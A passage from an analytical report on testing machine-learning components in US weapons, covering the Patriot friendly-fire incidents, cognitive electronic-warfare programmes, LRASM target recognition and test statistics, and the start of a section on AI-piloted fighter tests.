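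The criteria were too wide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says they covered missiles from around the world, and a British minister's statement in Hansard (2004) lists the criteria among the causes, along with the failed equipment and weak rules of engagement. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was operating autonomously, meaning separately from other units rather than without a crew. FlightGlobal also says the newly trained operators had up to 50 tracks to monitor and less than a minute to decide. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of friendly aircraft.

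### Which lessons apply to learned classifiers?

A classifier's settings have to suit the place where the crew will use it. Wide criteria make a crew less likely to miss a real missile but more likely to fire at a friendly aircraft. Setting the threshold of a learned classifier involves the same trade-off. In Iraq, wide criteria were especially risky because coalition aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy anti-radiation missiles.

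The crew's second check, the query, was weaker than it seemed. Suppose the software gives the missile symbol to 50 friendly aircraft for every real missile, and 1 friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer the query. Missiles never answer, so there will be one silent friendly aircraft for every two silent missiles. If the crew fires at every silent track with the missile symbol, a third of its targets will be friendly. A learned classifier with the same error rate would create the same danger.

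The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. But people did decide to fire on the Tornado, and they had little information beyond a symbol and an unanswered query. The board also found that Patriot could not combine its data with data from other sensors, which might have shown where the aircraft had come from.

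Learned software would make the repair harder. With written software, engineers can narrow criteria that are too wide, and investigators were able to trace an earlier Patriot failure, at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, to one calculation that became less accurate the longer the computer ran (The Register, 2004). If a learned classifier mistook a Tornado for a missile, engineers could add Tornados to the training data, but they would have to retest the whole classifier. Shaya's results suggest that a classifier trained without Tornados might well label one as something that was in its training data.

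Better testing might not have prevented the shootdowns. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled why a lasting fix had never attracted enough support.

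## How does machine learning change electronic warfare?

In electronic warfare, each side tries to detect and disrupt the other's radars and radios while protecting its own. Aircraft have long carried a library of known enemy signals, with a prepared response to each. Machine learning might let a jammer also respond to signals that nobody recorded before the war. DoD has funded research on this since at least 2011, but public documents don't show that any US jammer in service learns during a mission. Such a jammer would be very hard to test because enemies hide their wartime signals, the jammer gets only indirect evidence of its success, and most of the imitation enemy radars on US test ranges don't react to jamming.

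### A library of known signals

A radar warning receiver measures the radar pulses that reach an aircraft. Suppose the pulses have a frequency of 9.4 gigahertz, last 1 microsecond and repeat 1,000 times a second. Software compares these figures with those in the library, finds the entry for a missile battery's radar, warns the crew and selects the jamming technique listed there.

The technique may be plain noise, strong enough to hide the aircraft's echo. The jammer has the advantage at long range because its signal travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of the distance, while the echo weakens with the fourth power. If the aircraft halves its distance from the radar, the jamming becomes 4 times as strong but the echo becomes 16 times as strong, so at some point the echo stands out. The jammer can also send back copies of the radar's own pulses. A copy delayed by 10 microseconds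 looks like an echo from an object 1.5 kilometres farther away. Which technique works depends on how the radar processes its signals, so engineers need to know a good deal about a radar to write a useful entry for it.

Specialists need a recording of an enemy signal before they can develop a countermeasure, as Defense One's *DARPA's 'smart jammer' to throw enemy off balance* (2011) explains. They develop it in a laboratory, and units load it into their aircraft between missions. DSIAC's *AI and Machine Learning Enable Tactical Cognitive EW for the Soldier* (2016) says a response to a new signal used to take months. The Air Force was still trying to speed this up in 2023, according to Demarest's *Spectrum Warfare Wing's Koslov eyes fast retooling for 'wicked threats'* (2023), which covers the wing that supplies such data to fighters and bombers.

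A delay of months is tolerable if signals seldom change. The hardware of an older analogue radar largely fixed its signal, so a library entry could stay useful for years. Operators of a programmable radar can change its signal by loading new software. DARPA says that prepared countermeasures are less effective against such radars, and that future radars may adapt to interference by themselves. Some radars already jump rapidly between frequencies, which can confuse the systems meant to detect and jam them, according to FlightGlobal. A radar with five adjustable features and ten settings for each can send 100,000 different signals. Engineers could widen its library entry to cover them all, but a wide entry also matches other radars, much as Patriot's wide criteria matched a Tornado.

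### How the learned loop works

DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) programme aimed to automate the whole process in flight. Its software was meant to separate an unknown radar's signal from other signals, work out what threat the radar posed, create a countermeasure, and assess from the radar's behaviour whether the countermeasure had worked.

Pulses from many radars arrive mixed together, so the software must first sort them. Clustering, a form of unsupervised learning, can group pulses that have a similar frequency, length and direction of arrival. If a group doesn't closely resemble any known radar, the software treats it as new, but it can still infer something about the radar's purpose from how its beam moves. A radar whose beam sweeps past every few seconds is probably searching, while one whose beam stays on the aircraft may be guiding a missile.

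The software must then choose a response that might work against a radar it has no entry for. *Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026), a webinar by a consultant who has written a textbook on the subject, gives an example with six radio environments and nine countermeasures. Engineers have measured how well only some of the combinations work, and a model estimates the rest. Real systems have far more options, because a single transceiver may have more than 1,000 settings that software can control.

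Judging the result is harder, since the jammer has no access to the enemy's screen. It can only compare the radar's next signals with those it would expect if the jamming had worked. A tracking radar that goes back to searching may have lost the aircraft, or its crew may have decided to look for something else. Suppose the jamming works half the time. When it works, the radar goes back to searching 80 per cent of the time, and when it fails, 30 per cent. If the jammer detects a return to searching, the probability that its jamming worked is

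(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

An enemy crew who understood this could make the evidence worthless by imitating a lost track 80 per cent of the time when the jamming failed. The probability that the jamming had worked would then be 50 per cent, the same as before the jammer detected anything.

Finally, the software adjusts. A simple rule from reinforcement learning keeps an estimate, V, of how often each technique succeeds, and updates it after every attempt:

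new V = V + a(r − V)

Here r is 1 for an apparent success and 0 for an apparent failure, and a sets how much the latest attempt counts. Suppose V is 0.6 for noise and 0.5 for false echoes, and a is 0.2. One apparent failure lowers the estimate for noise to 0.48, so the jammer switches to false echoes. It has to switch quickly because unfamiliar emitters can be lethal in less than a minute, as Haigh argued in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology*. But when the rule reacts this quickly, one misread signal can make the jammer abandon a technique that was working.

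Large networks normally need many examples to learn anything new, so Haigh suggests training a network before the mission, freezing nearly all its parameters, and retraining only the last layer or a small separate classifier in flight. She also recommends building in known physics to make better use of a few observations.

Much of what companies sell as AI for electronic warfare may not learn during use. A classifier that engineers train on the ground and then freeze can recognise signals, but it does not learn from what happens next. In JED's *How AI is Rewriting the Rules of EW* (2026), Haigh compares such static models to airport luggage-scanning software. She reserves the word "cognitive" for systems that keep learning from their own actions.

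### What is research and what is in service?

DARPA ran ARC alongside Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), which applied the same loop to enemy radio links. Lockheed Martin (2016) announced that BLADE had countered radio threats in airborne tests in "minutes, not months". That is a contractor's claim, and minutes might still be too slow against a radar that guides a missile. DARPA's *BLADE* page now lists the programme as complete.

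DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project had six contractors by 2016, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop advanced electronic warfare (EW)* (2016). In *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016), BAE Systems, one of the six, reported a further $13.3 million for its work. Its software had already countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test, in which the simulated radar responds to the jamming. BAE's programme manager said in Mönch's *DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* that the next tests would use the most advanced radars in the US inventory. Those radars can react realistically, but they are American designs, and an enemy's may react differently.

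The clearest plan to put such software into service is for the Navy's EA-18G Growler, a two-seat jamming aircraft. The Navy's Reactive Electronic Attack Measures (REAM) project uses machine learning to recognise and jam unfamiliar or fast-changing radars. The Navy has awarded REAM contracts to Northrop Grumman, for $7.3 million, and to Vadum, a smaller company, for $9.4 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Vadum to support EW project to counter waveform-agile enemy radar*, 2019). Aviation Today's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* gave a target of around 2025 for moving REAM to the fleet. In February 2025, Janes' *USN's Next Generation Jammer aims to field digital-era electronic attack* described the Growler upgrade that includes REAM as still in development.

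Growler crews first used their new jamming pod, the Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band, in combat in 2024, and the Navy declared it ready for initial operations that December. Janes credits the pod with modern digital software but doesn't mention machine learning. Engineers still had to modify it to deal with a new high-frequency threat, which the Navy paid Raytheon to do in September 2024. A jammer that used machine learning might have needed them too, because software can't make a pod transmit at frequencies that its hardware doesn't support.

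In June 2025 Pacific Defense, a Californian company, announced a $9.1 million contract from the Office of Naval Research. The award text, in OrangeSlices AI's *Office of Naval Research AI/ML Intelligent C5ISR/EW Modular Open Suite of Standards*, describes an 18-month effort to develop and demonstrate one device that can both sense signals and act on them. Research funds pay for the work, which is due to finish in November 2026, so the contract is evidence of research rather than of a fielded jammer. The office gave the company a separate $18.4 million contract to run electronic-warfare algorithms on open-standard computers, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy taps Pacific Defense to run electronic warfare (EW) algorithms* (2025).

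Pacific Defense says its work for the Air Force includes flight tests of government electronic-warfare software, but it hasn't said in its releases that any squadron uses the machine-learned parts. The Army has applied AI to the crowded displays on which soldiers try to tell enemy signals from background noise, according to the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence improves Soldiers' electronic warfare user interface*. It has also asked for $156 million for advanced electronic-warfare technology in fiscal 2027, up from $86 million, Host (2026) reports in *All About the Army's Big Funding Boost for Advanced Electronic Warfare*. That budget line covers much more than machine learning.

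| Programme | Learned function | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (DARPA) | Countering unknown radars | Research; contract extended in November 2016 |
| BLADE (DARPA) | Countering unknown radio links | Research; flight tests by June 2016, now complete |
| REAM (Navy) | Recognising and jamming unfamiliar radars | In development, February 2025 |
| Naval Research sensor and jammer | Sensing signals and acting on them | Research; due to end in November 2026 |
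| Air Force mission systems | Processing radio signals | In development, with flight tests |
| Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band (Navy) | None stated publicly | In service since 2024 |

### Why peacetime accuracy can mislead

Armed forces commonly keep some radar settings for wartime only, so that nobody can record them beforehand. Suppose a classifier is right about 95 per cent of signals from known radars. It has no label for "unknown", so it gives every new signal the name of a known radar and is always wrong. If a fifth of wartime signals are new, its accuracy is

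0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 0% = 76%

If half are new, the figure falls to 47.5 per cent. Testers who had only peacetime recordings would measure 95 per cent in both cases. This is another example of distribution shift, and the enemy controls it.

An "unknown" label would help. If 200 of 1,000 signals were new, a classifier with this label might correctly flag 160 of them but also wrongly flag 80 of the 800 known signals. It would mistake the other 40 new signals for familiar radars, and each mistake would be likely to prompt the wrong response. Testers can estimate how well the label works by leaving some known radars out of the training data and checking whether the classifier flags them. The estimate will be too optimistic if the enemy's new signals resemble familiar ones more closely than the known radars resemble each other. An enemy could cause this by imitating a civilian radar.

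Simulated signals can fill some of the gaps. Wong and colleagues point out that radio signals, unlike photographs, are man-made, so engineers can often generate them with the same equations that real transmitters use. Developers can also insert simulated signals into recordings of a real, crowded spectrum. However, they can't accurately simulate an enemy's secret setting without knowing it.

The recordings that forces do have are also less useful than their volume suggests. In *Leveraging AI for testing military cognitive systems* (McHale, 2023), a manager at the test-equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz said that customers had plenty of collected signals, but that people still had to sort and label them by hand, and analysts often skipped the task for lack of time and money.

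### What the test ranges lack

A jammer also has to work when hundreds of signals arrive at once. Two pulses of 1 microsecond overlap if they start within a microsecond of each other. If n radars in the same band each send 1,000 pulses a second at random times, the probability that a given pulse overlaps at least one other is

1 − e^(−0.002(n − 1))

About 2 per cent of pulses overlap with 10 radars, rising to about 33 per cent with 200. At the higher number, software that sorted pulses perfectly on a quiet test range may combine two radars into one or report a third that does not exist.

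No US range had enough emitters, or enough kinds of emitter, to imitate the radar, GPS and data-link jammers of a major power, according to the fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*. Testers therefore couldn't recreate a realistic density of signals for any electronic-warfare system. Ranges also lacked the instruments to record which signals were present, so testers often couldn't find out why a system had performed badly. Civil aviation rules sometimes limited GPS jamming. The fiscal 2025 edition again recommends more emitters of more kinds, so the shortage probably remains.

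Another gap may be more serious for a jammer that learns. Most of the imitation radars on ranges and in laboratories reproduced a threat's signal but not the processing behind it, including the logic that a modern radar uses to resist jamming. Testers can still check whether a frozen classifier recognises such a signal. But a jammer that learns gets no feedback, because the imitation radar sends the same pulses whether the jamming succeeds or fails. Testers could see which response the jammer picked, but not whether it correctly judged the effect and adjusted. DOT&E said this shortfall critically affected its ability to test US jamming. It also expects enemy systems to learn, in which case a test's outcome would depend on the order in which the two systems had adapted to each other.

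Testers also have reason to move indoors for secrecy, since an enemy may intercept signals sent over an open range. A laboratory can generate thousands of signals cheaply and keep them secret, but its results depend on how well its models represent real threats. Recent shipboard electronic-warfare programmes had only two threat models validated by US intelligence agencies. DOT&E adds that rivals are developing weapons faster than DoD can produce validated models of them.

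### A different system after each flight

Suppose 20 Growlers take off with identical software that learns in flight. Each receives different signals in a different order, so they may land with 20 different sets of parameters, none of which the testers have examined. Haigh argues that testers should check the learning process instead of the finished model. They would measure how quickly the software learns from new examples, whether it stays stable while learning, and how accurate its confidence estimates are.

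Each trial would be a whole mission in which the software starts from the approved model, meets a sequence of signals and adapts. Testers would then check the resulting model. If 299 missions produced no unacceptable result, the trial-counting formula would let testers claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of missions would produce one. The missions would have to resemble real ones, with radars that react. A process test therefore allows for a model that keeps changing, but it relies more heavily on equipment that ranges lack.

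### Freeze the software, limit it or let it adapt?

The simplest option is to freeze all learning during missions, which keeps the tested software in use, and let engineers add new signals after the aircraft lands. The cost depends on how many signals are new. Suppose an adaptive version gets half the new signals right, but learning from misread evidence lowers its accuracy on known signals from 95 to 90 per cent. If a fifth of signals are new, it is right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the frozen version. If q is the share of new signals, adaptation improves overall accuracy when

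0.5q > 0.05(1 − q)

which means when more than about 9 per cent of signals are new. An enemy who sends deceptive signals could reverse the result. If the deception cuts accuracy on known signals to 75 per cent, the adaptive version is right only 70 per cent of the time. Nobody can know either number before a war, so a peacetime test can't settle which version is better.

In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, Paul Tilghman, who managed the work at DARPA, argued that electronic warfare suits autonomy because the software doesn't control a lethal weapon and can correct a bad decision almost immediately. He added that the risk of being unable to counter a new radar is very high. His argument is persuasive for mistakes such as spending a few seconds on the wrong technique against a distant search radar. It is much weaker when a radar is guiding a missile, because the aircraft could be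 shot down within a minute, possibly before the software corrects itself. A jammer that picks the wrong frequency could also cut off friendly radios or reveal the aircraft's position.

Tilghman accepted autonomy only "within the right constrained profile". For example, engineers could let the software choose among nine techniques they have already tested, while a written rule blocks friendly frequencies and caps the power. The software could still choose a technique that doesn't help, but it could not invent a harmful one. Testers would examine nine techniques instead of every combination of settings, a number with 302 digits if there were 1,000 settings that could each only be on or off. The drawback is that all nine techniques might fail against a new radar.

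Letting the software choose only from a limited set of techniques seems the most defensible option while test ranges lack radars that react to jamming. The software could adapt its choice of technique during a flight, then return to the approved model after landing until engineers have reviewed what it learned. Haigh also recommends moving in small steps from fixed lookup tables towards full learning.

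Faster updates would also reduce the need to learn in flight. The Navy used to release new Growler software every two years, and in fiscal 2025 it began moving to smaller, more frequent releases. Aircraft could also share what they detect during a mission, so that only the first one to meet a new radar does so without warning. NATO has a standard, CESMO, for sharing such observations in real time, but Haigh told JED that the United States has largely failed to adopt it, and that permission to share is harder to get than the technology.

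## How is machine learning entering cruise missiles?

For decades, cruise missiles have navigated long routes and homed in on targets by following procedures that engineers wrote. Machine learning could help them recognise a warship among merchant ships, or navigate without satellite signals. However, the Pentagon's published descriptions of its main anti-ship missiles don't confirm that any of them uses machine learning to recognise targets. The best documented of these missiles is the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), whose software finds and identifies a ship after launch. If that software used machine learning, testers would struggle to assure it, because a shot costs about $5 million and most test shots have been easier than combat. The crew may also have no way to correct a mistake after launch.

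### Guidance by written procedure

A cruise missile flies like a small uncrewed jet. Its inertial navigation system estimates its position by measuring every acceleration and turn and adding them up. Small errors accumulate. If the system drifts by 1 kilometre an hour, a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour will be half a kilometre off after half an hour, when it has travelled 450 kilometres. Satellite navigation corrects the drift, unless an enemy jams the signal.

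Terrain matching, which the Navy's Tomahawk missile has used since the 1980s, needs no satellites. The missile measures the height of the ground below it at n points along its path, and a computer compares these heights, h₁ to hₙ, with a stored map. For each possible position p, it calculates the average mismatch:

D(p) = (1/n) × (|h₁ − m₁(p)| + … + |hₙ − mₙ(p)|)

Here mᵢ(p) is the height the map gives for point i if the missile is at p. Suppose the missile measures heights of 120, 135 and 128 metres. If the map gives 121, 133 and 129 for one position and 118, 120 and 140 for another, the average mismatches are 1.3 and 9.7 metres, so the computer picks the first position. Nearer the target, the computer can compare a camera picture with a stored image in much the same way.

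Engineers can predict where this method will fail. Over a flat desert, D is about the same everywhere, so planners route the missile over distinctive hills. Snow or a demolished building can spoil an image match, but planners can allow for either if they know about it.

A stored map can't locate a ship, because ships move. While a missile flies 500 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour, a ship travelling at 30 knots can move up to 31 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 3,000 square kilometres. The missile therefore needs a seeker, or updates during its flight. Seekers are much older than machine learning. In 1945, the Navy's Bat glide bomb found ships with its own radar, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021).

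### What could learned software add?

Target recognition is the most persuasive use of machine learning in cruise missiles. Engineers can write a rule that checks a ship's length and the layout of its masts against stored descriptions, but the rule may fail when an island or another vessel hides half the ship. A trained classifier might work better, provided its training images included such scenes.

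A network could also estimate the missile's position by matching a camera's view of the ground with satellite images taken in another season. Its mistakes would be easier to contain than a seeker's, because a simple hand-coded check could reject any position farther from the inertial estimate than drift could explain.

Missiles that share what their sensors detect could divide themselves among several ships instead of all hitting one. Hand-written rules can assign the targets, although a policy trained in a simulator might adjust better when some missiles are lost. Sharing also spreads errors, so if one missile mistakes a ferry for a destroyer and the others accept that identification, all of them may attack the ferry.

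Rerouting around an air-defence radar is the task that least needs machine learning, because route-planning software has long used methods written by programmers. Recognising an unfamiliar radar from its signal is harder, and jammers face the same problem.

### What is known about LRASM

The Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter and the Air Force's B-1B bomber both carry LRASM. The launching aircraft gives the missile an initial cue of the target's location. The missile flies towards that location until a radio-frequency sensor identifies and locates the ship, and an infrared seeker then guides the missile to a chosen point on the hull, according to DOT&E.

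NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a page from the Navy's aviation command, says the missile uses "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" to find specific targets from imprecise cues. The aim is for the missile to depend less on surveillance aircraft, radio links and GPS. BAE Systems' *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) RF Sensor* describes the seeker in similar terms. Both descriptions would fit either a trained classifier or a set of written rules, so neither shows whether the missile uses machine learning.

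*Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014) described a 2013 test in which the LRASM missile lost contact with its operators halfway through the flight. Its software selected one of three ships, and the missile hit a 260-foot unmanned freighter. The Pentagon later confirmed to Markoff that it classed LRASM as semi-autonomous. Gubrud (2015) disputed the label because the missile can search for a fleet and pick out one ship while out of contact with any person.

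Whether the disputed label fits depends on what the crew selects before launch. If they choose a particular destroyer and the missile looks for that ship, the label fits DoD's definition. It is harder to defend if they choose a patch of sea and leave the missile to attack any warship it finds there. The label determines which rules apply, but testers need similar evidence in both cases because the software could mistake a ferry for its target.

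The claim that LRASM uses machine learning comes from the trade press. *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the next version, C-3, introduces machine learning for mission planning, telling targets apart and coordinating attacks. DOT&E lists the C-3 upgrades as longer range, communication beyond the line of sight and a better library of threat targets. A better library could mean a retrained classifier or more written entries. The claim is plausible, but a contract or test report naming the trained component would be much stronger evidence.

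Longer range would make recognition more important because the target would have more time to move. Military & Aerospace Electronics gives C-3 a range of nearly 1,000 miles (1,600 kilometres). A 30-knot ship could travel about 100 kilometres while the missile flew that far. Without updates on the ship's position, the missile would have ten times as much sea to search as after a 500-kilometre flight, probably with more civilian ships in it.

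The evidence on the Naval Strike Missile is also incomplete. GAO reported AI work on the missile in 2022, and Naval News' *U.S. Navy Requests Major Strike Weapons Package in Budget Request* (2026) mentions an updated seeker with improved target recognition, but that improvement could have come from a sharper camera rather than machine learning.

### Golden Horde and the cheaper missiles

The Air Force Research Laboratory's Golden Horde project tested cooperation between weapons in 2020 and 2021, using glide bombs instead of cruise missiles. The bombs exchanged data by radio and chose from a list of "plays" that people had approved beforehand, such as switching to a more important target. The laboratory said the bombs did not use AI or machine learning to decide independently what to strike. The project shows that weapons can cooperate by following written rules.

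Fighters dropped two bombs in the first test, four in the next and six in the last. In the first test, the bombs communicated and identified a more important target, but engineers had loaded the wrong software. The new commands never reached the navigation system, so the bombs flew to a default location. Testing the decision software alone would probably have missed this fault, because it lay in the connection between that software and the navigation system.

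The Air Force is also buying much cheaper cruise missiles. Its fiscal 2026 budget request included about $656 million for 3,010 weapons in the Family of Affordable Mass Missiles, or roughly $218,000 each. In August 2025 the State Department approved selling Ukraine 3,350 Extended Range Attack Munitions, another low-cost design, for an estimated $825 million including support. The sale notice lists satellite and inertial navigation units but no machine learning component. Anduril, a defence company that has competed for this kind of work, advertises missiles that cooperate with one another. Such cooperation need not involve machine learning, since Golden Horde's bombs cooperated by following prewritten plays.

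| Programme | What the software does | Evidence that it is learned |
|---|---|---|
| LRASM 1.1 | Finds and identifies a ship after launch | None in official descriptions |
| LRASM C-3 | The same, with longer range and a new radio link | Claim in the trade press |
| Naval Strike Missile | Recognises target ships | Official report of AI work in 2022, no details |
| Golden Horde | Shares data and switches targets | Laboratory said it did not use machine learning to choose targets |
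| Low-cost missiles | Navigate to a target | None in the sale notice; cooperation advertised by one company |

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour that identifies a ship 20 kilometres away will hit it 80 seconds later. To stop a mistaken attack, an operator would have to receive a picture, recognise the error and send a command in that time. LRASM C-3's new link might allow this, but the Navy wants the missile to work when an enemy has jammed such links. Jamming will prevent the missile from attacking if it needs an operator's permission, or prevent the operator from cancelling a mistaken attack if it doesn't.

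The risk also depends on how many other ships are nearby. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1 per cent of merchant ships as the target, and its errors are independent. With four merchant ships in the search area, the chance that it mislabels at least one is 3.9 per cent. In a busy strait with 20, it is 18 per cent. A missile that is acceptable in the open ocean could therefore be unacceptable near a port, even with the same software.

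An enemy can make both kinds of error more likely by setting out decoys that imitate a warship or by making a warship look like a merchant ship. Engineers could program the missile to ditch in the sea whenever its classifier has low confidence. That would protect ferries but waste some missiles, and it would not prevent mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence.

### What would eight hits prove?

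The Navy asked for 177 LRASMs in its April 2026 budget request for just over $900 million, Naval News reports, or about $5.1 million each. At that price, the 22 test shots without a failure needed to show 90 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence would cost $112 million. The 299 needed to show 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence would cost $1.5 billion and use more missiles than the Navy requested for the year.

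Suppose the Navy can afford eight shots, and all eight succeed. At 90 per cent confidence, the reliability they support is the R for which R⁸ = 0.1:

R = 0.1^(1/8) ≈ 0.75

A missile that failed one time in four would still have a 10 per cent chance of passing this test. The result is even weaker evidence that the missile won't attack the wrong ship. If a ferry was near the target in every shot, eight clean results would show only that the missile picks the ferry less than 25 per cent of the time. Without a ferry there, the test wouldn't measure that risk at all.

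In the first LRASM tests, in fiscal 2018, the Navy and Air Force fired eight missiles from B-1Bs, four singly and four in pairs. DOT&E reported that the missile had engaged a moving ship "with limitations", but did not give a result for each shot. In fiscal 2019 the Navy fired four more from F/A-18Fs and had two hardware reliability failures, according to the DOT&E annual report entry *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*.

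The office's assessment of the 2017–2019 tests, as DOT&E summarised it in 2020, found multiple hardware and software failures and limited operational realism. If all 12 shots had succeeded and were independent, they would have shown with 90 per cent confidence that the missile was at least 83 per cent reliable. With two failures, that figure would have fallen to about 61 per cent. DOT&E hasn't said whether the hardware faults caused any misses. The missile was already in service on both aircraft by the time the assessment was complete.

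Engineers then developed an upgrade, LRASM 1.1. The Navy fired three with inert warheads on two days in 2022. DOT&E also mentions a 2023 test but doesn't say how many missiles it involved. In 2024, the Navy fired a salvo of four in March and one missile with a live warhead in July. The July shot was meant to measure the damage to the target, but faulty instruments failed to collect the data, DOT&E reports. In March 2025, the Navy fired a salvo of seven at a moving target.

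Missiles in a salvo share the same weather, target and software, so treating these 15 shots as independent trials would overstate the missile's proven reliability, even if all had succeeded. Fifteen independent successes would support a reliability of at least 86 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. If each of the five firing days counts as a single trial, the figure falls to 63 per cent at the same confidence. DOT&E has put the results of the seven-missile salvo in a classified report.

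The conditions were also easier than combat. DOT&E concluded from the 2024 tests that LRASM 1.1 could hit its target in "benign" conditions. The 2025 salvo was more realistic and demanding, but DOT&E still described the weapon tests as benign overall. Money is only part of the problem. DOT&E has also asked for more moving ship targets and test ranges that can handle several long-range missiles at once.

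Cheap missiles could make it easier to run enough tests to measure how often a learned seeker fails. At $218,000 each, 22 missiles would cost $4.8 million, less than one LRASM, and 299 would cost $65 million. The Air Force would still have to pay for aircraft, targets and range time, but it could plausibly afford enough trials. It is less certain that the Air Force will use missiles this way, since each test would reduce its stock.

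### Testing a missile without launching it

In captive-carry testing, an aircraft carries the missile with its sensors and computers switched on but never releases it. Before LRASM's first launch, a B-1 carried one off southern California and collected data from it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Anti-Ship Missile Completes B-1 Captive-Carry Tests*. Later, engineers mounted LRASM's sensors and control unit in a Sabreliner, a small business jet, and made 54 test runs.

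This gives testers many more chances to check recognition. The jet can fly past fishing boats, tankers and naval vessels from different angles, then return the next day in different weather. If the classifier made no mistakes in 54 independent runs, the formula would support 96 per cent reliability for recognition at 90 per cent confidence. Engineers used the actual runs to develop the sensors and collect data, not as a pass-or-fail test. They can also replay the recordings through a retrained classifier without another flight.

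Replaying can't fully reproduce a real attack, in which each label affects where the missile steers and therefore what its sensors detect next. A business jet also can't fly just above the waves and into a ship, so tests on one leave out the last few seconds of the flight. They also don't cover the missile's engine, wings or fuze.

Testers can cover those with other methods and combine the results. If a successful attack needs a good launch and flight, correct recognition and a working fuze, then

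R = R(flight) × R(recognition) × R(fuze)

with each factor measured on missiles that have passed the earlier steps. Estimates of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 give 0.88 overall. For the fuze, the Navy fired LRASM warheads along a track on a rocket sled into ship-like targets. But a missile that arrives off course may view the ship from an unusual angle, where its classifier is less reliable than it was on the jet. Some complete shots are therefore still necessary.

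News reports can blur the difference between carrying a missile and launching it. The War Zone's *Flight Testing of Air Force's New Nuclear Armed Cruise Missile Well Underway* points out that only some of the nine "flight tests" in a Pentagon report on another missile were free flights.

### What has to be true of the simulator

The Navy plans to judge LRASM largely by simulating whole attacks, because it can't recreate a defended enemy fleet on a test range. It first has to validate the simulator. Engineers fire a real missile, record what its sensors and computers do, run the same attack in the simulator and compare the results. If the results match closely enough over a wide enough range of conditions, officials accredit the simulator, meaning they approve it for a stated use.

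Counting hits and misses in a few real shots would be a weak test of the simulator. Suppose it predicts 99 per cent success and the true figure is 90 per cent. Eight real shots would still all succeed 43 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent if the simulator were right. Ten thousand more simulated attacks would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Engineers learn far more from the details of each shot, such as when the sensor first detected the ship and how far off its position estimate was.

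LRASM's simulator has been a problem from the start. DOT&E warned in its 2017 and 2018 reports that engineers were struggling to model the radio-frequency sensor, which identifies the target ship. In 2022, according to DOT&E, the Navy dropped simulation from a quick assessment of LRASM 1.1 because it had too little flight data to accredit the simulator. Other weapons may have similar problems. GAO found in July 2026 that few major programmes reported having digital twins (virtual copies that engineers update with data from the real system) that fully met its recommended practices.

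The Navy needs the simulator most for jamming, decoys and crowded water. Agreement between the simulator and live shots in calm conditions doesn't show that the simulator is right about those situations, so DOT&E wants the remaining live tests to include more realistic threats.

A learned seeker would again raise the standard for the simulator, which would have to reproduce whatever features the classifier responds to, including ones that engineers don't know about. In radar tests by Camus and colleagues, simulated images were an imperfect substitute for real ones. A simulator with an unrealistically clean sea could make a classifier look better than it is. Even if the Navy validates the simulator against its own target ships, it still has to show that the model of an enemy destroyer is accurate.

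DOT&E reported that the Navy put LRASM 1.1 into service in November 2023 without first running the operational test it had scheduled. The Navy has since upgraded all its earlier LRASMs to this version. In March 2026 DOT&E was still recommending that the Navy finish validating the simulator, and in June The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026) described the missile as still in operational testing.

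## Can an AI-piloted aircraft be tested safely?

Test pilots have safely flown jets controlled by machine-learning software, including in mock dogfights with a crewed F-16. A person on board could always switch the software off, and written limits kept the jets clear of the ground and other aircraft. The flights are good evidence that this way of testing works, but much weaker evidence that the software would win a real fight, partly because the opposing aircraft was sending it its position. The Air Force is now buying uncrewed fighters, which have no room for a safety pilot, and there is no public account of how much of their software is learned.

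### Three parts of a pilot's job

A fighter pilot flies the aircraft, chooses tactics and identifies targets. Software can take over any of these tasks, and engineers can either write its rules by hand or train it. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others. A program that flies perfectly may still attack at a bad moment, and one with excellent tactics may mistake a friendly aircraft for a target.

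Automatic flying is much older than machine learning. Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, writes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the Sperry Corporation built the first autopilot in 1912. He also explains that the F-16 is hard to control because its designers made it unstable so that it would turn quickly. A flight-control computer has to correct it constantly. When a pilot moves the stick, the computer calculates how to move the control surfaces to produce the response the pilot wants.

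In the best-known tests, machine-learning programs called agents took over the pilot's stick, rudder and throttle, while the flight-control computer still moved the control surfaces. The agents learned to fly and choose tactics, but the computer's hand-written software kept the aircraft stable.

### How the agents learned to dogfight

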